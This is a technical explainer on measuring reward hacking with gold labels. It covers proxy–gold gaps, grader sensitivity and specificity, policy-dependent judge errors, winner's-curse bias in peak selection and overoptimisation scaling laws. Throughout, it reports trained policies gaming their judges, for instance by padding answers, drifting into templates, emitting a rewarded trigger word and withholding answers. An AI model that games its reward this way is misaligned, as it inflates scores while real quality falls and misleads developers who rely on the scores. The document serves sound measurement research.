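# Gold labels for measuring reward hacking: human raters, stronger models and their errors

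## What a gold label is and how it reveals reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises the score it is trained on without getting better at what its developers meant the score to measure. Most such scores stand in for what developers actually want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (short programs that check a piece of code) for working software. To find out whether a rising score reflects better work, researchers grade the same outputs again using a source they trust more, usually human raters or a stronger AI model. These second grades are called gold labels.

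In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from OpenAI, checked every answer against its rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. This score kept rising until almost the last checkpoint, while the answers grew to about four times their original length. Stronger models compared these answers with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric, and rated them more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Overall quality dropped by more than two points on a seven-point scale.

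The policy is the model being trained. GPT-4o-mini is the judge, a language model that grades the policy's outputs, and the proxy score is the judge's score, which training pushes up. Mahmoud and colleagues got their gold labels from a panel of three leading models from different developers, which graded the same answers against the same rubrics. A policy's gold score is the average of the gold labels on its outputs, and the proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score. In the medical run, the gold score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 training steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the proxy score was still rising.

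The proxy score could not have shown this by itself, because it rises in the same way whether an answer is better or exploits the judge's mistakes. Testing on new questions does not help either. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts the problem with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones. A hacking policy earns a higher score on new questions too, and the fault lies in the score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a policy on one collection of medical rubrics and graded it on a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the policy's answers on this unseen benchmark still climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers was falling.

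A developer can't expect to avoid the problem by choosing the proxy carefully, either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over all possible policies, this holds only when the proxy or the true reward is constant, so that it ranks all policies equally.

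### How training puts pressure on a score

A judge can grade from written instructions. The older kind of grader, still in wide use, is a reward model, which learns from comparisons. Lambert sets out the standard recipe. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A language model with an added output layer gives each answer a single number, r₁ for the chosen answer and r₂ for the rejected one, and a formula named after Bradley and Terry converts the difference into a probability that a rater would choose the first:

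P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. To subtract one reward model's score from another's, a researcher must first put both on a common scale, for example by expressing each in standard deviations over a fixed set of answers. Two judges applying the same rubric can skip this step because both already score from 0 to 100%.

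Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score higher. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, the policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and the training algorithm made answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. Over hundreds of these steps, any habit that reliably earns credit grows stronger, whether it is sound reasoning or a tidy bulleted summary. Best-of-n sampling selects for high scores without any training. The policy writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n makes the system more likely to find good answers, but also answers that the grader overrates.

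Researchers usually measure how far this pressure has moved a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. To compute it, they sample answers from the trained policy, calculate how many times likelier each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the policy's typical answers have become about seven times likelier, the divergence is about 2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near the starting model.

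KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, so even a change of style that affects no score increases it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the study that set the pattern for gold–proxy comparisons, also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-n does for a similar gain. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing stages of one method, but a poor guide to which of two methods has optimized more strongly.

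### What researchers use as gold

A gold label keeps its value by staying out of the policy's reward. If the policy trained on it directly, it would become another proxy, open to the same exploitation. Nothing about how a grader is built makes it gold. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job of scoring generated text. Developers use reward models to train a system and metrics to monitor it, and the main difference Gehrmann sees between them is that metrics tend to be more specialised.

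Cost pushes in the same direction. Yang and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens for the judge that scored every training answer and $3 for the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could afford to consult only every twenty steps. The references in use differ in price, and each rests on an assumption of its own:

- Human raters. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves*, for example, uses people's ratings of 1,600 summaries as the target for a reward model and a model judge. This assumes that raters notice the flaws that matter in the time they have.
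- Domain experts, such as the medical and science specialists whose pass-or-fail labels Mahmoud and colleagues used to check their panel. This assumes that experts read closely and interpret a criterion alike.
- A larger reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let one with 70 billion parameters stand in for human annotators while models of 0.6 to 4 billion served as proxies. This assumes that the large model's preferences resemble people's.
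- A stronger judge, as in *Rubric Dropout*. This assumes that a more capable model also grades better, including on the odd answers that long training produces.
- A panel of judges from different developers. This assumes that the members do not share blind spots.
- Hidden tests, which check a program's behaviour and which the policy can neither read nor edit. This assumes that the tests cover what users need from the program.

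### Three targets behind one word

The word "gold" suggests truth, so readers can confuse the chosen reference's verdict with the judgement a careful expert would reach given enough time, or with what the developer wanted. An experiment on creative writing illustrates how these can differ. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had drawn more votes, and used its verdicts as gold labels. The model agreed with the vote order on 79% of held-out pairs, but humans wrote all of those stories, so the figure is little evidence of how well the model judges stories a policy writes after long training. The votes record what Reddit readers liked. An experienced editor might rank the stories differently, and the developer of a writing assistant might care most about whether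 a story suits the user's request. Raychev and colleagues call their evaluator a "learned anchor" and not an established measure of writing quality.

A reference can also apply its instructions correctly and still miss what the developer wanted. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with a much better training judge. Given the rubric, the panel of three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. When asked without the rubric which answer was better overall, the same models preferred the starting model's on 78.4%. The most likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A long answer that mentions everything can therefore score well even if some of it is wrong.

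Careful human judgement can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that labellers sometimes choose the option that only appears to match their intent, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the gap as the difference between the proxy and the developer's true objective, which nobody observes. Every measured proxy–gold gap uses a reference's judgement in place of that objective, so it is an estimate whose quality depends on the reference.

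### A widening gap and a falling gold score

Researchers read two patterns as signs of reward hacking, and the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* has both. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy score kept rising, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. These are separate claims because, although the gap must widen when the gold score falls and the proxy score rises, it can also widen for a whole run without the gold score falling.

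In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against reward models and used two larger reward models as gold, with all scores in standard deviations. Gold scores rose less than proxy scores and then levelled off. By the end of training, the share of the proxy gain that gold did not back (one minus the gold gain divided by the proxy gain) was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. In the main runs, the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the plateau. Policies can still get worse while the average gold score stays flat. Those trained against one of the reward models left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% to 21% before training.

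The gap between proxy and gold scores can widen even when the policy has learned no trick. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus random noise that is independent of quality and equally variable. Answers selected for a high proxy score are then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues discuss this effect as one form of Goodhart's law. As selection continues, both quality and the gap keep growing. A widening gap is therefore a reason to discount the reported progress. A falling gold score is a reason to stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The period of training when the proxy score rises and the gold score falls is called overoptimisation.

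A fall in the gold score is also stronger evidence of reward hacking than a large gap between the gold and proxy scores. Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the size of their gap, because a gold judge that is stricter than the training judge would produce a large gap from the first step. A constant bias like this shifts the whole gold curve up or down. It cannot make the curve turn downward while the proxy score rises, although an error that changes with the policy's outputs could.

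How far the gold score has to fall to count as reward hacking depends partly on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts hacking only when the true reward drops below that of a base policy. If the starting model is the base policy and the panel's rubric score is the gold label, the first medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues doesn't count as hacking, because its score started at 0.25 and ended at 0.36. The run does count if the gold label is instead the ratings made without the rubric.

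## How errors in gold labels change the measured gap

The effect of a grader's mistakes depends on how its labels are used. If the labels train the policy, the mistakes change the policy. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in training rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one of those studies, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from about 5% to 72% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded one trigger, "python". The policy learned to produce the trigger, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a wrong reward can slow the growth of true quality, leave it unaffected or even speed it up.

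The policy never trains on gold labels, so errors in them don't change the policy, only the gold score that the researcher sees. That score can stay level while the policy gets worse, or fall while the policy is fine.

### From true quality to the reported score

The simplest gold label is a yes or a no: the output is good, or it isn't. Let θ be the share of a policy's outputs that are truly good, as a careful expert with enough time would judge them. A grader's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it rejects. The outputs it accepts are then a mixture of good ones it was right about and bad ones it was wrong about:

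measured gold score = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives a more useful form:

measured gold score = (1 − specificity) + J · θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is Youden's J, a standard summary of a diagnostic test. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate.

Suppose that training lowers the true share of good outputs from 0.40 to 0.30, and that the gold grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Before training, the grader correctly accepts 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 of the outputs and wrongly accepts 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, so the measured share is 0.48. After training, it is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41. The measured fall of 0.07 is the true fall of 0.10 multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.70 here. As long as the error rates stay constant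 and J is above zero, an imperfect grader shrinks any change by a factor of J but preserves its direction.

The measured level is also wrong, by 8 points before training and 11 after. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader overstates quality when θ is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it above that point. For the grader in the example, that point is two-thirds. Both the starting model and the trained one fall below it, so the grader overstates the quality of both, by a larger amount for the worse model.

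Clinical statisticians have known about this shrinkage for decades. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalysed a sildenafil trial that used a questionnaire to classify whether each man had returned to normal function. By that measure, 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo had recovered, a difference of 34 points. The questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88, so J was 0.85, and correcting for these errors raised the difference to roughly 40 points. Most of the correction came from the placebo group, where the recovery rate fell from 14% to 2%. When few cases are truly positive, even a low false acceptance rate produces most of the measured positives.

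Constant error also distorts the gap between proxy and gold scores, and it can make real improvement look like reward hacking, which it cannot do with the gold score alone. For example, when a policy's true quality rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and the proxy score tracks quality perfectly, the proxy score rises by 0.10 but the gold score rises by only 0.07. The gap widens by 0.03, so 30% of the proxy gain looks unsupported, although the policy has exploited nothing. If both graders have constant error rates, the gap changes by the difference between their J values times the change in quality. It stays constant only if the two graders are equally good at telling good outputs from bad, or if quality doesn't change.

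### Random, constant and policy-dependent errors

The equation treats all mistakes alike, but whether a mistake would recur matters a great deal. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates an evaluator's bias, which affects every judgement of the same kind of item, from noise, which varies randomly from one judgement to the next.

**Random error** varies from one judgement to the next, as when a tired rater slips or a judge model answers differently when asked twice. It averages out over many outputs on a numerical scale, but not fully on yes/no labels, because a grader can only err downwards on a good output and upwards on a bad one. A grader that flips 15% of its verdicts at random would report 0.43 and then 0.36 in the example, again a fall of 0.07. So random error shrinks a real fall, and in a small sample it can also hide the fall or produce one by chance.

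**Constant bias** is steady leniency or strictness. On a numerical scale it only shifts the gold curve, but on yes/no labels it also flattens it. Adding graders who share the bias removes little of it. In Arbuzov's model, averaging twelve graders whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent graders, although it cuts noise to 29% of a single grader's.

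**Policy-dependent error** is the kind that can reverse a conclusion. The grader's error rates change because the outputs change. Epidemiologists know the same problem as differential misclassification, in which a test errs at different rates in the two groups under comparison. With different rates before and after training, the reported change becomes

J₀ · (change in θ) + θ₁ · (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ₁) · (change in specificity)

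where J₀ is the grader's J before training and θ₁ the true quality after it. In the running example the true fall contributes −0.07. Bad outputs make up 0.70 of what the trained policy writes, so a 0.10 drop in specificity adds back exactly 0.07.

The table sets out the cases, with a proxy score that rises from 0.60 to 0.80 in each.

| Gold grader | True quality | Reported gold score | Reported gap |
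|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.50 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 throughout | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.39 |
| Specificity drops to 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.12 → 0.32 |
| Specificity drops to 0.65 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.515 | 0.12 → 0.285 |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.725 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.39 |

If specificity drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the measured fall disappears, and if it drops to 0.65, the fall becomes a rise. The gap still widens in both cases, but by less than it should. The last row matches the second in everything the researcher can observe, but the policy has not got worse. Instead, the grader has started to reject good outputs, perhaps because of their new format. If sensitivity fell to 0.62, even a real improvement from 0.40 to 0.50 would produce the same measurements.

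Shifts in specificity this large do occur. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with judges that saw each solution but no answer key. The answers were known, so Wang could track the judges' true error rates during training. The strongest of the main judges, which had 7 billion parameters, at first accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers and 22% of the larger one's. Later in training it accepted 47% and 54%. Its specificity fell by more than 0.30 in both runs, while a shift of 0.15 was enough to reverse the result in the example. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

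Those judges supplied the reward, so training directly rewarded the policies for fooling them. A gold judge does not supply the reward, so its specificity should hold up better. But a grader can lose specificity even when no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. The verifier's sensitivity also depended on the questions. It wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest.

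A gold judge is also easier to fool if it resembles the training judge, because a policy that learns to fool one may fool the other. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their gold evaluator and proxies all use Qwen3 models, and that part of the advantage they measured could reflect this similarity rather than human preference. If two graders accept exactly the same outputs, the measured gap is zero, however bad those outputs are.

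*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a case on real data in which a judge's errors reversed the gap between two models. These were different models rather than two checkpoints of one policy, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's, so it put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The 95% confidence interval, from 7.9 to 17.3 points behind, excluded the true gap. A second judge produced a reversal of nearly the same size.

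A measured gap can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%, yet the 2.5-point gap it reported was almost exactly right. Its J was below 0.2 for both models, so if its error rates had been the same on both, it would have reported a gap of less than half a point. Its error rates differed slightly between the models, and by chance this offset the shrinkage.

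### Can a fixed bias bend the gold curve?

Yang and colleagues treat a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises as hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge could not produce that pattern. The equation supports this for a single kind of yes/no verdict. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant and J is positive, the gold score rises and falls with true quality and peaks at the same step. They describe only a bias that shifts the curve by a constant, but the argument also covers a bias that flattens it. The same reasoning applies to the proxy score, so with constant error rates both curves would follow true quality and move in the same direction. When they move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

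That does not show which judge changed. If the training judge changed, the policy has learned to exploit it, but if the gold judge changed, the fall may be an artefact, as in the last row of the table. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy. They also observe that the training judge over-credits certain criteria and that the policy's late answers drift towards templates of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Both observations make exploitation the more likely explanation, but they don't settle the question, because a gold judge that had become unfairly harsh on templated answers would produce the same pattern.

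A large fall in the gold score is harder to attribute to errors by the gold judge than a small one. Suppose the judge was accurate at the peak and true quality never declined afterwards. On the medical questions, the gold score averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, 3 points below its peak of 31.2%. To produce that drop by itself, the judge would have had to start rejecting about a tenth of the criteria that answers really met, which is plausible. In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. The judge would have had to reject about a third of the criteria that answers met, so judge error is a much less plausible explanation for that drop.

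When a gold judge grades with a rubric, it can have fixed error rates on every type of criterion and still get the direction of a change in the total score wrong. Suppose half of the rubric concerns presentation, which the judge grades well (J = 0.9), and half concerns factual accuracy, which it grades poorly (J = 0.4). If presentation improves by 0.10 and accuracy drops by 0.15, the true score falls by 0.025. The judge reports a gain of 0.09 on presentation and a loss of 0.06 on accuracy, so its total rises by 0.015. If presentation instead worsens by 0.10 and accuracy improves by 0.15, a real improvement shows up as a decline. These errors arise because the policy gains quality on one type of criterion and loses it on another, and the judge measures the two changes with different sensitivity. Reporting gold scores separately for each type of criterion reveals such shifts, which a single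 average hides.

The direct way to check whether a gold judge's error rates have changed during training is to measure them on the outputs it is labeling. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates of verifiers used in training on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and the same advice applies to gold judges. Error rates from a general benchmark, or from the starting model's answers alone, cannot show such a change.

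### How many labels a fall requires

Even constant error rates make a real fall harder to detect. The measured change is J times the true change, but the random variation from sampling a limited number of outputs stays about as large. The number of labels needed is proportional to the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so it grows roughly as 1/J².

In the running example, a researcher with perfect labels needs about 350 outputs from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.40 to 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level. With the grader whose J is 0.70, the reported fall is 0.07 and the researcher needs about 790. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.60 has a J of 0.35, which raises the number to about 3,200. These figures assume that each checkpoint answers a separate sample of prompts. If both answer the same prompts, the researcher can compare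 them prompt by prompt and usually needs fewer outputs, but a low J still increases the number needed. Mistral Large's J on Gemma's biology answers was 0.094, which implies that it would need more than a hundred times as many labels as a perfect grader.

Statistical correction does not recover the precision lost to label errors. Dividing the reported fall of 0.07 by 0.70 restores the true 0.10, but it enlarges the sampling error in the same proportion. The variance of Lee and colleagues' corrected score therefore has J² (here 0.70²) in its denominator, and it includes extra terms for the uncertainty in the error rates.

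*Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital trial that measured whether doctors had recorded a conversation about the goals of a patient's care. With 2,512 patients and perfect labels, the trial could detect a difference as small as 5.4 percentage points between its two arms. With labels from a language model that read the records, the smallest detectable difference rose to 7.6 points. The model had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, so J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was about 0.72, and dividing 5.4 by J gives 7.5. The trial would have needed nearly twice as many patients to detect a 5.4-point difference with the model's labels. The team chose to have people check the passages that the model flagged.

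Collecting more labels reduces only random error. If specificity has dropped to 0.70 on the trained policy, the expected change in the gold score is zero, so no sample is large enough to detect the real change. At 0.65, the gold score is expected to rise, and a larger sample makes the researcher more confident of an improvement that did not happen.

### Picking a peak from noisy scores

Researchers find where overoptimisation begins by looking for the highest of many gold scores. When the scores are noisy, the highest tends to be one that an error has raised. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimated the prize wins.

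If N checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score will exceed the true value by an average of σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That multiplier is 1.03 for 4 checkpoints, 1.77 for 16 and 2.04 for 30. Suppose a researcher grades 500 fresh outputs at each of 30 checkpoints and the true gold score is 0.48 throughout. The standard error is about 0.022, so the highest score will be about 0.046 too high on average. Scores at later checkpoints will average close to 0.48, so the policy will seem to peak and then lose almost five points even though its quality never changed.

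The overstatement is smaller when the checkpoints really differ. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) multiply the overstatement by the share of the variation between scores that comes from noise. It is smaller again when every checkpoint answers the same prompts, because no checkpoint then benefits from an easier set. Neither effect removes the bias, and the remaining bias adds in full to the apparent fall, because the researcher subtracts an unselected late score from a selected early one.

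Selection can therefore offset the shrinkage caused by grading errors. In the running example, constant errors reduce the measured fall from 0.10 to 0.07. If the researcher picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good early checkpoints as the peak, using 500 fresh outputs for each, selection adds about 0.034 to the measured fall. The two errors roughly cancel, so the reported fall is about 0.10, close to the true value.

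Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. Each system reused one small set of test items for these decisions, and Hu and Tang compared its final score on that set with its accuracy on 600 other items. The score was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

Differences between checkpoints of a single training run also reflect both luck and real decline. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests about 20 checkpoints per run with 100 attempts each. One method's best checkpoints succeeded 74.0% of the time on average, against 67.9% for the last five. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate near 68%, the best measured rate would on average be almost 9 points higher through luck alone, which is more than the observed gap of 6. Luck adds less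 on tasks that the robot nearly always passes or fails. Other declines are too large to be luck. On one task, closing a dishwasher, one method's runs peaked at 97% on average and ended at 27%.

In *Rubric Dropout*, the reported peak is the highest of about 30 gold scores from a single run. Luck probably accounts for only part of the 3-point medical fall from that peak. When Yang and colleagues resumed their main runs from saved checkpoints, the new gold scores were within 0.7 points of the old ones. If each score has a random error of about half a point, picking the highest of 30 adds a point at most. Differences between runs are a bigger concern. Two runs of a smaller model with identical settings averaged 23.1% and 26.2% late in training, so a 3-point fall in one run doesn't reliably predict how far another would fall. The 22-point science fall is too large for either effect to matter much.

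The bias is easy to avoid. A researcher can fix the comparison in advance, as *BiGym 2.0* does by reporting the average of the last five checkpoints. Alternatively, the researcher can split the prompts, choose the peak on one half and score both the peak and the final checkpoint on the other. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the bias by scoring the chosen checkpoint on both halves of such a split and comparing the results. Splitting makes the final measurement less precise because it leaves fewer prompts. When Hu and Tang re-scored their starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

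## Experiments where the truth is fixed by construction

A researcher can eliminate labelling errors by defining one grader's verdicts as the truth, which gives that grader a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Gao and colleagues brought this design to language models in October 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, because the effects were small and fitting a curve requires measurements at many levels of optimisation.

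### The 2022 experiment

The gold grader was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, however close the two scores were. They made 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, so the gold labels affected the policy only through the proxy. Finally, they scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

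To make the scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and expressed gold scores in standard deviations. A gold score of 0.8 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above the starting policy's average gold score.

One large batch of answers gives the best-of-n result for every n. If we sort N answers to a prompt from lowest to highest proxy score and draw n of them at random, best-of-n picks the answer in place i when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. This happens with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold score of best-of-n. Later studies, including *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by Wang and colleagues, use the same estimator.

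One example from the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the 12-million-parameter proxy scored the correct one, "A sponge", highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The proxy gave the tornado sentence 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48.

### Two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

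best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α reflects the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and they don't expect it to hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

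Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

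With the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or the best of about 150 answers. At the best of 60,000 answers, 400 times as many, d is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.53. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.36 and β = 0.12, the gold score peaks at 0.89 when d = e², or about 7.4. The policy is then 55 nats from its starting point.

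The exponential makes the reinforcement-learning peak very sensitive to β. If β is 0.09 instead of 0.12, the peak moves out to about 400 nats and the gold score there doubles to 1.8. A small error in the fitted β therefore causes a large error in the predicted peak. This matters because Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed for proxies of every size in reinforcement learning, so a larger proxy's whole advantage came from a smaller β. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size.

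Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the proxy–gold gap was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty widened the gap without raising the gold score at any given divergence. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. They warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

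### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Gao and colleagues give two main explanations for the shape of the curves. One is the noise effect described earlier, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Write μ for the average gold score, ν for the average noise and x for a particular proxy score. Then

expected gold score given x = μ + (x − μ − ν) · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

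The formula is exact if gold scores and noise are both normally distributed, and nearly exact if the gold scores are normal and the noise is small and bounded. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold scores, the fraction is 0.75, and an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1.5 points above average on gold. The fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind can create a gap between the scores but can't make the gold score fall.

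Since the gold score did fall, there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues point mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra words have stopped helping. They attribute most of β to this failure, and they attribute the amount by which α is lower than the proxy curve's slope to noise. This reading of the fitted coefficients is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the two causes separately.

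If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, fresh labels on the policy's current outputs should help. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting the distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy trained before each. If the coefficients stay the same, the total gold score is k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), which simplifies to d(α − β log d) + βd log k. In the example above, four stages would add about 1.2 to a peak of 0.89. They did not test this prediction, and it must break down when the stages become very short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies such retraining and compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores instead of the usual averages, which can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring outputs, the ones that influence the policy most.

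### More comparisons, and noisier ones

The 2022 study found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but it found no simple rule for how much better. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule in September 2026. Their model treats the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy allowed a KL divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they can't help a policy do better than pick the best of those, so the gain is at most roughly σ√(2 log 2M), or less if only some of the answers are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can't exceed the lower of these two limits, so once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further gain in this model and risks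 exploiting the proxy's errors.

To test this, they trained proxies on M comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, only slightly better than the 99.0% explained by log M. The results do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained 57% and 80%. Labelling more comparisons therefore helps slowly. Under a pure √log M law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gain by 40%.

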